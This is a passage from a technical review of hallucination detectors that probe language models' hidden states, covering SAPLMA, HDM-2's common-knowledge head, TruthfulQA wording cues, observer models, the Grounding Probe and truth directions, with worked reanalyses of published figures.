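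The True-False dataset, built to train the probe, has 6,084 short sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, a program filled in templates from reference tables. It made the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" from the hydrogen row, then took a value from another row to make the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

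The classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe, and a high score means "true". Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. A probe tested on cities was not trained on any sentences about cities, so it can't succeed by memorising which cities are in which countries. The table gives its average accuracy over the six topics. Half the sentences are true, so guessing would give about 50%.

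| Layer (of 32) | OPT-6.7b | Llama 2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 83.0% |
| 20 | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% |
| 32 (last) | 64.5% | 71.1% |

The last layer is the worst for both models. Its hidden state feeds directly into the prediction of the next token, so it may keep less of the information that doesn't affect that prediction. Early layers are also limited, because they mostly process words and grammar and have not yet combined them into a claim. The best layer is usually between the middle and the end. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) reports that in Qwen3 models with 28, 36 and 64 layers, the median best layers were 19, 25 and 57 when the probe read the complete answer.

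Accuracy also varied by topic. At layer 16 of Llama 2, the probe correctly classified 92% of sentences about cities but only 69% of those about chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training data contained much more about cities. If so, the probe works best on claims that are common knowledge in the ordinary sense, as HDM-2 requires.

Three comparisons suggest that the probe used more than wording. The same classifier trained on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, was right only 54% of the time. Prompting OPT with a few labelled examples gave about the same accuracy. With shuffled labels, the classifier reached only 62.5% accuracy on its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it was not just memorising sentences.

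The probability that a model assigns to a sentence is a poor substitute for a probe, because it depends on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times as high as "The world is round and rotates", but the probe gave the false sentence a truth score of 0.03 and the true one 0.62. The probe still had trouble with rare words, and gave "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" a score of 0.05, although a basketeer is a basketball player.

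### From templates to sentences that models write

The sentences in the True-False dataset are simpler than those in a chatbot's answer, so Azaria and Mitchell had OPT write 245 sentences making factual claims. Three people checked these by searching the web. The probe's accuracy fell to 63.6% at its best layer, which was now 28 instead of 20. It rated about 70% of the sentences true, although only 48.6% were. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 improved accuracy to 71.3%. GPT-4, prompted to mark each sentence true or false, reached 84.4%.

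Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and got nearly the same numbers. But they objected to the dataset because many of its false sentences are absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A model would rarely write such sentences, so detecting them is of little use.

A harder version of the test used false values to which the model assigned a high probability. On this version, the probe for layer 16 of Llama 2 was right 74.5% of the time when trained on the original sentences and 76.9% when trained on the new ones. The hidden states therefore still helped to identify false sentences when the model assigned them as high a probability as true ones.

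The probe did much worse on the models' own answers to trivia questions. Servedio and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept only those the model answered correctly about half the time. The probe's average accuracy was below 60% at every layer of both models. But this selection removes the questions a model answers correctly every time, which are the best examples of common knowledge. The result therefore shows that a probe is weak where the model's knowledge is unreliable, but is less informative about claims such as where the Louvre is.

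Results are better on ordinary trivia questions. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) retrained SAPLMA on three newer models and got AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.82 on TriviaQA. Mrykhin and Malykh got about 0.76 with a linear probe on each of three Qwen3 models, although the largest has more than 50 times as many parameters as the smallest.

Adding a few trainable vectors to the start of the model's input, which changes the hidden states but not the model's weights, raised AUROC on the largest model from 0.76 to 0.87. A plain linear probe may therefore miss information that the frozen model could supply, although the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

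### HDM-2's common-knowledge head

Paudel and colleagues put a shallow classifier head on the frozen Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. They tried several intermediate layers and kept the one with the best balanced accuracy on held-out validation data. Performance rose through the lower layers, peaked at layer 25 of 36, and fell towards the end. They don't specify whether the head is linear or has hidden layers like SAPLMA's.

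The training data came from True-False, TruthfulQA and AIMon's own collection of model-written answers, HDMBench. AIMon's software package loads the head separately from the context module and gives it its own threshold, which one of the package's examples sets to 0.8. At that threshold, HDM-2 would flag the claim about the hospital's regional enrolments in the response with greetings but not in the one without.

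Paudel and colleagues compared the head with three general-purpose models, which they prompted without examples. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Qwen-2.5-3B, prompted | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | GPT-4o, prompted | HDM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | 64.7 | 89.1 | 92.1 | 87.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 48.6 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 80.4 |
| HDMBench | 59.7 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 71.7 |

HDM-2 beats Qwen, the model it was built on, by 12 to 32 points, so training a classifier on Qwen's hidden states works better here than prompting Qwen for a verdict. The comparison with GPT-4o is harder to interpret. HDM-2 scores lower on the simplest dataset, slightly higher on HDMBench, and 30 points higher on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4o does no better than chance.

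Part of HDM-2's advantage comes from training on the same three datasets, where it learned how the labels and sentences in each usually look, while GPT-4o had only a prompt. Where a dataset had no standard split, Paudel and colleagues used 25% of it for testing, 15% for validation and the rest for training.

The split may also have put closely related sentences in both the training and test data. Paudel and colleagues don't mention keeping a topic of True-False out of training, as Azaria and Mitchell did, so the 87.3% isn't comparable with SAPLMA's 83.0%. For TruthfulQA, they don't state whether they kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the split. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's creators, many of the reference answers are deliberate paraphrases of each other, so the head could have learned a test answer's label from a paraphrase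 in the training data.

The prompt put GPT-4o at a further disadvantage because GPT-4o had to judge whether each sentence was a "well-known fact", whereas TruthfulQA's labels record only whether an answer is true. For example, the benchmark's correct answer to "What's on your mind right now?" is "I have no comment", which is not a well-known fact.

In their announcement of HDM-2, Paudel and colleagues treat recall as the share of hallucinated examples that a model detects. With that definition, the published figures imply that GPT-4o flagged about 65% of the false TruthfulQA answers and about 65% of the true ones. We might expect this if the model was judging how familiar a sentence was instead of whether it was true.

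A lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* tested models on a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. The same "well-known fact" prompt did little harm to GPT-4o's performance on True-False, where the true sentences are mostly plain encyclopaedia facts.

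### How much of TruthfulQA depends on wording

A classifier can also do well on TruthfulQA without any factual knowledge. The questions target misconceptions, so the correct answer is often a denial. For "Can water be turned into wine?", the correct answer begins with "No" and the incorrect ones with "Yes". According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

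Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured how far such cues go. They described each answer by six features:

- the number of negations;
- whether the answer opens with one;
- the rate of hedging words;
- the number of words;
- the average word length;
- the variety of the vocabulary.

A linear classifier given only these features, without the question, separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy on 790 balanced pairs. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

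This audit is relevant to HDM-2 because the audit's classifier scored each answer on its own, as HDM-2's head does with each sentence. A balanced accuracy of 80.4% is 30 points above chance but only about 11 or 12 above what six simple features can achieve. A hidden state with 2,048 numbers could easily encode negation and length, along with cues that the six features omit. The gap is approximate because the two results come from different versions of TruthfulQA, and it doesn't prove that the head used wording at all.

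Some of the cues have a sound basis. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. But a detector that associates negation with truth can make mistakes on other questions. If the kettle assistant writes "No, water does not boil at a lower temperature on a mountain", the detector is more likely to pass this false claim.

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) described a decision tree that could theoretically answer the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. The tree eliminates options that imply other options and picks the odd one out. HDM-2 can't do this because it doesn't choose among a list of answers, so the result is less damaging for this purpose than it looks.

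*Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response* (2023) describes a classifier that used only linguistic properties to detect truthful answers from four GPT-3 models, with up to 78.7% accuracy. But its accuracy on answers from Davinci, one of the larger models, stayed between 75.6% and 76.5% regardless of which models' answers it was trained on. That would happen if the classifier mostly guessed the more common label, so the result is weak evidence that an answer's style indicates whether it is true.

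To remove the cues, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly deleted the pair of answers that most reinforced the overall pattern, then restored pairs that did no harm. This left 476 pairs on which the six features have an AUROC of 0.528, close to chance. Retraining HDM-2's head without those pairs and then testing it on them would better show how much it relies on knowledge.

The problem is worse in some other benchmarks. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, a popular hallucination benchmark, false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. The same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973 there, so a high score could reflect little more than answer length.

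### What HDM-2's score on HDMBench probably means

HDMBench contains answers to questions about documents, so it is closer to HDM-2's intended use. The published results on it appear to mix two ways of calculating precision, recall and F1.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.4 | 51.4 | 58.7 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| HDM-2 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 74.4 | 71.7 |

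F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it must lie between them. GPT-4o's F1 is correct for its precision and recall, but HDM-2's F1 of 73.6 is lower than both its precision and its recall. HDM-2's recall is also identical to its accuracy.

Both oddities would occur if HDM-2's figures were class-weighted averages. To calculate these, a program works out precision, recall and F1 separately for hallucinated and sound sentences, then averages them in proportion to the size of each class. Suppose class *k* has *n*ₖ of the *N* sentences and the detector gets *c*ₖ of them right. The weighted recall is then

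Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × (*c*ₖ / *n*ₖ) = Σₖ *c*ₖ / *N*,

which is just accuracy. A weighted F1 can fall below both of the other averages, because it averages two harmonic means.

We can test this explanation with the balanced accuracies. GPT-4o has a balanced accuracy of 67.1% and a recall of 51.4%, so it must have correctly labeled 2 × 67.1 − 51.4 = 82.8% of the sound sentences. Its overall accuracy is 69.6%, which implies that about 42% of the test sentences are hallucinated. The figures for Qwen and GPT-4o-mini give the same share.

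Now let *r* be HDM-2's recall on the hallucinated sentences alone. Balanced accuracy makes its success rate on sound sentences 1.434 − *r*, so

0.42*r* + 0.58(1.434 − *r*) = 0.744,

which gives *r* ≈ 0.55. Its precision on the hallucinated class would be about 78% and its F1 about 64%. As a check, averaging these with the matching figures for sound sentences gives a weighted precision of about 75% and a weighted F1 of about 73%, very close to the published values.

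This is an inference from the published numbers, and Paudel and colleagues don't mention weighted averages. If it is right, HDM-2 caught about 55% of the hallucinations and GPT-4o about 51%. HDM-2 wrongly flagged about 11% of sound sentences, compared with 17% for GPT-4o. HDM-2's lead in F1 would be roughly 5 points instead of 15. In the announcement, Paudel and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's low recall could create "significant business risk", but HDM-2's recall would be only slightly better.

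AIMon's model card gives a third set of figures, an F1 of 85.5% on HDMBench and 80% on TruthfulQA. The HDMBench figure may combine both of HDM-2's checks, but the card doesn't specify this. It refers readers to the paper, which reports common-knowledge results of 73.6% and 83.7%. Balanced accuracy is the safest basis for comparison, because class weighting doesn't affect it in the same way. HDM-2's balanced accuracy on HDMBench is 4.6 points higher than GPT-4o's, but HDM-2 was trained on data from the same source as HDMBench.

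A more informative test would include GPT-4o, given some labelled examples and asked whether each sentence is true, and a second classifier trained on surface features of the same sentences. The difference in performance between this classifier and HDM-2's head would show how much the hidden states contribute.

### Asking again or searching

Two other kinds of method test common-knowledge claims without a trained probe. One samples several answers to the same question from a model and compares them. SelfCheckGPT, the best-known version, flags a sentence when the other answers don't agree with it. If an assistant writes that Metallica comes from Canada and five new answers all place the band in the USA, the sentence gets a high inconsistency score.

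A related measure, semantic entropy (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If nine of ten answers are "USA" and one is "Canada", the entropy is 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If the answers divide evenly among five countries, it is 1.61. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. If the model repeats the same misconception every time, the entropy is zero and the method misses the error.

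A detector that searches the web instead writes a query, retrieves pages and checks the sentence against them, as a context check does with supplied documents. Searching can therefore cover facts that no model has learned, and it gives the user a source to read. Its results depend on finding the right page, and for a popular misconception, some of the pages may repeat the myth.

The following table applies the three methods to different kinds of claims. The entries are predictions based on how each method works, not test results.

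| Claim | Probe | Repeated answers | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Metallica comes from Canada." | Flags it | Flag it | Flags it |
| A wrong population for a small village | Unreliable, because the model may not know | Probably flag it, but might flag the right number too | Flags it if it finds the census |
| "Bats are blind." | Flags it if the model learned the correction | Pass it if the model repeats the myth | Flags it if it prefers reliable pages |
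| "Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics", with models trained up to 2023 | Passes it | Pass it | Flags it |
| An invented staff discount at the kettle shop | Can't settle it | Probably flag it, but might flag the real discount too | Finds no evidence |

Probes take much less work than the alternatives. AIMon reports that HDM-2 takes about 0.2 seconds per check on a data-centre GPU, though more than four minutes on an ordinary processor. For an answer with three candidate sentences, comparing it with five new answers means generating all five and making 15 comparisons. Searching means at least three queries and three judgements by a second model, and usually more, because one query often isn't enough.

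Few studies compare all three approaches on the same claims. Those that compare probes with uncertainty measures that need less computation mostly favour probes. On TriviaQA, the probe SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.82. Zhang and colleagues found 0.70 to 0.78 for perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own words, and 0.59 to 0.72 for a measure based on entropy. Perplexity was as good as the probe on one of the three models. SAPLMA was also trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, which the other two measures don't use.

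Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report a larger gap for names, dates and citations in long answers. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.90 and a small neural network 0.95, while entropy and perplexity scored 0.51 or lower. These results call for caution because the reported accuracies match the AUROCs to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error, and because the description of the training method mentions adapters on the supposedly frozen model.

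The labels in that study came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for evidence on each name or date. Azaria and Mitchell's three judges also used web searches to label OPT's sentences. Developers can therefore do the searches once, when they create the training data, and then use a probe that needs little enough compute to run on every answer. The probe won't learn about later events, so a claim about the current prime minister still needs a search.

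## Can one model's hidden states judge another model's text, and do they track truth?

HDM-2's common-knowledge check runs on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, but the kettle assistant may run on GPT-5, whose hidden states nobody outside OpenAI can read. The check therefore feeds the finished sentence to Qwen and probes Qwen's hidden states. A model used this way is called an observer. Paudel and colleagues justify the substitution with the hypothesis that neural networks trained on similar data develop comparable representations of facts, so one model's representations can help evaluate another's claims. Their example is the fact that the Louvre is in Paris, which appears in so much text that any large model should have learned it.

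### The argument for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text. As the data and tasks grow, a representation has to satisfy more constraints, so fewer candidates remain. Larger networks are more likely to find the best candidate, and training favours simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

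They also give a mathematical version for an idealised world, in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. A network that learns which observations occur close together ends up with representations *f* that satisfy

*f*(*a*)·*f*(*b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant.

The logarithm is large when *a* and *b* occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose that among a million passages, 100 mention the Louvre, 10,000 mention Paris and 90 mention both. If the two were unrelated, we would expect one passage to mention both, so the ratio is 90 and its logarithm is about 4.5. One-to-one observations preserve these probabilities, so networks trained on images and those trained on text should arrive at the same values.

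Real text doesn't meet the one-to-one condition. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this for observations that lose information or contain randomness, and people also write things that are false. A high value means that people often mention two things together, but a sentence joining them can still be false. For example, "bat" and "blind" often occur together, although bats can see.

Huh and colleagues measured how much two networks agree about which items are similar. For each item, they listed its *k* nearest neighbours in each network and computed the share that appeared in both lists. If one network places the Louvre nearest to the Orsay, the Prado and the Uffizi, and another places it nearest to the Orsay, the Prado and the Eiffel Tower, the overlap is two thirds. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones agreed more with each other. Better language models also agreed more with vision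 models about Wikipedia images and their captions, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether that is a strong or a weak result. None of these new experiments tested whether two language models know the same facts.

### What later tests left standing

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why similarity scores can be too high. Some measures give unrelated networks a positive score when hidden states have many dimensions and there are few test items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to score high by chance.

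To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions and recomputed the score each time. They then set the new zero at the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceeded. If the raw score is 0.40 and that level is 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

The correction removed much of the evidence for convergence. Under centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities among the items at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Under the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more similar in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between items. They also show that the overlap expected by chance between two unrelated layers is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k*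 neighbours and *n* items. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance but far from full overlap.

Agreement between two models about which sentences are neighbours is a weak basis for checking facts. "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Rome" differ by one word and could be close neighbours in both models, even if only one model has learned which is true.

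*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the objection that measures based on correlation can't determine what a representation is about. If a mental state occurs when someone sees a horse, and also when they see a cow in the dark, correlation alone can't settle whether it stands for "horse" or for "horse or cow in the dark". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The same problem arises for a hidden state that occurs with both true sentences and familiar ones.

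### Similar states and shared knowledge

HDM-2 doesn't strictly need the convergence hypothesis, because its probe uses only Qwen's hidden states. The model that wrote the text could have completely different representations without affecting the result. Most sentences in the True-False dataset were written by a template-filling program, which has no hidden states. But Qwen must still have learned the fact in question, and similar representations don't guarantee that.

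In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 16 language models, including Qwen-2.5-3B, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models' hidden states were more alike on problems that most of them failed. Similarity, measured by CKA, averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 main models solved, and 0.830 on problems that ten or more solved. This pattern did not hold for mathematics.

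The absolute similarity scores mean little, because networks with random weights scored 0.864. Each group had only about 200 problems, while each hidden state had well over a thousand numbers. Gröger and colleagues found inflated scores under this condition. The two groups were similar in size, though, so inflation doesn't easily explain the difference between them. If models can be this alike on questions they get wrong, similarity is no evidence that an observer knows the answer.

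Usama and Chang also trained a probe on one model's hidden states to predict whether that model had answered correctly, then applied it to a second model's states and answers. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common label. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) has the subtitle "Better Alignment Does Not Mean Better Probe Transfer". HDM-2 doesn't need its probe to transfer between models, because it trains and uses the probe on the same Qwen model. A developer who replaced Qwen with a newer observer would probably need to train a new probe.

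### The Grounding Probe

The best evidence that an observer can judge other models' text comes from the Grounding Probe, which Rathmayr and colleagues released in October 2026. It is a context check that estimates whether the supplied documents support an answer.

1. The observer processes the documents, question and answer as one text of up to 4,096 tokens. It generates nothing.
2. The probe takes the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one middle layer and averages them. With Qwen2.5 3B, the result is a single list of 2,048 numbers.
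3. It rescales each number using the mean and spread in the training data. Principal component analysis then reduces the list to 512 numbers by keeping the combinations that vary most.
4. Logistic regression, the linear classifier with a sigmoid from the previous section, turns the 512 numbers into a probability that some part of the answer lacks support.

Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on 15,090 labelled answers from RAGTruth. With default settings and no reduction to 512 numbers, the probe nearly memorised these answers. Its AUROC was as high as 0.9995 on the training set but at most 0.851 on the test set. The reduction shrank the gap between training and test AUROC to 0.013 or less. A stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well without any reduction.

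Averaging over the answer's tokens also mattered. In a smaller experiment, it gave AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.803, compared with 0.632 to 0.703 for the second-to-last token alone. An unsupported phrase can be anywhere in a long answer, and the last few hidden states may retain little about it.

The four observers were three sizes of Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on the RAGTruth test set. For comparison, Rathmayr and colleagues asked each observer whether any part of the answer lacked support and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The resulting AUROCs were 0.661 for the smallest Qwen, 0.728 for the largest and 0.418 for Llama. Llama's value is below 0.5, which means it tended to rate sound answers as more suspect than unsupported ones, so the prompt evidently didn't work for it. The team used one untuned prompt and treats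 the prompting figures as lower bounds.

The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the prompted models were given none. The labels follow conventions that the prompt didn't explain, such as how to treat empty Wi-Fi fields. Training the observer model itself may work better than probing it. HDM-2's context module, built on a Qwen model of the same size, has an F1 of 85.0% on RAGTruth, compared with 73.8% for the probe on Qwen2.5 3B. But HDM-2 had additional training data, so the difference isn't due to the method alone.

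### How far the Grounding Probe generalises

RAGTruth's answers come from six models, none of which served as an observer. The probe on the largest observer had an AUROC of 0.811 on answers from GPT-4 and 0.916 on those from Llama 2 13B. Its average AUROC across the six models was 0.857, lower than the 0.894 it had on all answers together. Some models hallucinate much more often than others, so a probe can score higher on the combined test just by recognising the kind of answer that usually contains errors.

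Rathmayr and colleagues simulated an unseen generator by retraining the probe without one model's answers and then testing it on those answers. In the strictest version, they also removed the test prompts from the training data. AUROC fell by 0.003 on average, and they estimate that an unseen generator would lower it by no more than about 0.02. But all six models date from 2023, and their errors may be easier to recognise than those of a model from 2026.

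The probe's F1 was much lower where hallucinations were rare. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 hallucinated in about 10% of their test answers, and across all their test answers the probe's F1 was 0.40 at the default threshold, compared with 0.76 on the full test set. Part of this drop is expected, because F1 usually falls when the class being detected is rarer.

The team also tested the probe on HaluEval without training it on that dataset. AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. The team cites the question-answering result as evidence that the probe learned more than RAGTruth's labelling conventions, but a probe that had only learned to flag long answers could also do well there, because Namjoo and colleagues found that length and other surface features are nearly enough to predict the labels in that part of HaluEval. Length matters less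 on RAGTruth itself, where AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when the team compared answers of similar length.

None of these results shows that an observer knows whether a claim is true, because RAGTruth's labels record only whether the documents support it.

Rathmayr and colleagues also tried the reverse, training probes on whether answers given without documents were correct. On RAGTruth, these probes had AUROCs of only 0.642 to 0.723. They also differed from the main probes in other ways, including the layer and numerical precision, but the AUROC gap between the two sets was still 0.080 to 0.208 after the team removed the largest of those differences. Correctness and support seem to need separate probes. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, also build separate detectors for answers from memory and answers with documents,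 because a passage can change which internal signals predict a correct answer.

### Finding where a hallucination starts

A score for the whole answer doesn't show which words are wrong. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tested whether an observer can find the first token of a hallucinated span, and whether it does so better than the model that wrote the text.

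They labeled each token as outside a hallucination, the first token of one, or a continuation of one. For each token, they joined the outputs of five attention modules and five feed-forward modules in the observer into one list, then trained five classifiers on these lists. The simplest classifier treats each token separately. Others process the whole sequence, and three of them add a layer that discourages impossible label orders, such as a continuation without a start.

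The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. The area was 0.471 using hidden states from Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) processing text from SmolLM2 (1.7 billion), and 0.362 using SmolLM2's own hidden states. Random scores would give 0.024, the share of tokens that start a hallucination.

Gemma 2 is the more capable model, which could explain its advantage. Gupta and Buscaldi therefore also tested the small SmolLM2 as an observer of the larger Mistral 7B, on question-answering data from RAGTruth.

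| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with label rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with label rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| Random scores | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The observer does better in three of five comparisons, but the test set contained only 57 hallucination starts and each result comes from a single training run. For the best classifier, the published recall figures correspond to about 11 starts found from SmolLM2's states and 12 from Mistral's. This is too little evidence to conclude that observers do better, but it suggests that they needn't do much worse. Gupta and Buscaldi chose the ten modules by how differently they responded to sound and hallucinated text, but ten picked at random did about as well on SmolLM2's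 own text. The method therefore doesn't show where in the model the information is.

### Truth or association

A common-knowledge probe has a harder task than these detectors because its input doesn't contain the evidence. Even if it separates true sentences from false ones, it may be using a feature that correlates with truth.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) credits Marks and Tegmark (2024) with much of the evidence that models represent truth itself. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separate along a line in a model's hidden states, called a truth direction. A probe for this direction also worked on new topics and sentence structures. However, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the sentences they had been trained on. A classifier that accepts "Paris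 is in France" should flag "Paris is not in France", but these did not do so reliably.

Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the failure with two directions. One separates true from false sentences regardless of negation, and the other reverses when the sentence is negated. In simplified numbers:

| Sentence | True? | General direction | Reversing direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | Yes | +1 | +1 |
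| "Paris is in Australia." | No | −1 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in Australia." | Yes | +1 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in France." | No | −1 | +1 |

The two directions have identical values in the first two rows, so a probe trained only on sentences like these can't learn to tell them apart. Suppose it gives the general direction a weight of 1 and the reversing direction a weight of 3. It correctly scores the first two sentences +4 and −4, but it scores the third −2 and the fourth +2, so it gets both negated sentences wrong.

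The reversing direction is positive whenever a sentence pairs Paris with France, even if the sentence contains "not". In this example it measures association, much like the co-occurrence formula of Huh and colleagues, so it would also be positive for the false claim "Bats are blind".

Poulis and colleagues examined all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on plain sentences about cities was almost perfect on them from layer 4. On negated sentences, its AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was about 0, so it ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. By the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds. The reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, compared with 10% for the general direction. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers.

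The two sides of the dispute may therefore be describing the same process at different layers. HDM-2's head uses layer 25 of 36, which is encouragingly late, but the process may unfold at different depths in Qwen and Llama. Testing the head on negated True-False sentences would be an easy way to settle this.

Poulis and colleagues also found limits that choosing a better layer doesn't remove. Truth directions for arithmetic, and for sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", appeared in later layers than those for single facts, and probes generalised worse as the number of steps grew. An observer's hidden states could encode every fact that a claim relies on and still give the probe nothing useful about the combination. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements carried over to logical combinations and to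 question answering. But it found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and a three-billion-parameter observer may not be capable enough to have them.

### Truth or wording

A probe can also pick up the style of a benchmark. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from only 50 questions by averaging the difference between a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers. They did this separately for science exam questions and for TruthfulQA. In most of the five models, the two directions were nearly at right angles. The researchers interpret them as separate representations of factual correctness and calibrated truthfulness.

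Wording could explain part of this more simply. True answers in TruthfulQA contain more negations, so the direction found from that benchmark could partly represent negation and hedging. In three models, the science direction raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points over ranking answers by the model's own probabilities, while a direction from TruthfulQA itself raised it by 38 to 45 points. Most of the gain therefore required examples from the same benchmark, which HDM-2's head also had.

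Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a correction for such cues. It places a probe's score between a floor, which simple features of the input can already achieve, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from the full input:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

HDM-2's head has a balanced accuracy of 80.4% on TruthfulQA, compared with 68.9% for six wording features. With 68.9% as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, the head recovers 11.5 / 31.1, or 37%, of the gap. With a coin toss as the floor, it would recover 61%. The 37% is only a rough estimate because the benchmark versions differ. Garg applied this method to four well-known probing studies, including one on truth, and found that some of their claims held up, while others could largely be explained by the text itself.

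Wording doesn't fully explain the detectors' success, however. Liu and colleagues compared classifiers trained on the text alone with a detector that uses hidden states and three other internal signals from Qwen3.5-9B. The text classifiers came within a few points of the detector on familiar datasets but fell far behind on the hardest unfamiliar ones. Hidden states alone still achieved AUROCs of 0.795 to 0.917 on three unfamiliar datasets when the model answered from memory. These hidden states came from the model that wrote the answers, so another model's might work less well.

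### Do hidden states contain more than the model's answer?

Armstrong and colleagues believe that models' hidden states contain more information about correctness than their outputs reflect. On science questions, their hidden-state direction had an AUROC of 0.693 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.578 for the model's own probabilities. *Do Hidden States Know More than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, an October 2026 paper, concludes the opposite. The answer depends largely on which baseline the hidden states are compared with.

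Hidden states add only small gains over stronger baselines. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added them to a baseline that combined several signals from the output. This raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions, and by 0.002 and 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a fixed database. On the database task, the identifier in the answer was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.983 with Qwen, so a probe could score highly by learning a list of real identifiers.

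*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states with simple features of the prompt as predictors of whether an answer would be correct. Hidden states added at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper's explanation is that correctness depends on how the output relates to the world, and a model need not represent that relation.

That explanation also accounts for why the Grounding Probe's gain was large and the others were small. To judge support, an observer compares two texts that are both in its input. It can check an answer about ultrasound scans against a leaflet without knowing anything about ultrasound. To judge truth, it has only what it learned in training. The Grounding Probe was also compared with a weaker baseline, a single untuned prompt. Hidden states may therefore reveal a great deal about support but add little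 about truth beyond what a well-designed question would elicit. Paudel and colleagues' comparison of HDM-2's head with a prompted Qwen can't settle whether this holds for common knowledge, because they too used only one prompt, which asked about "well-known" facts.

### A fact newer than the observer

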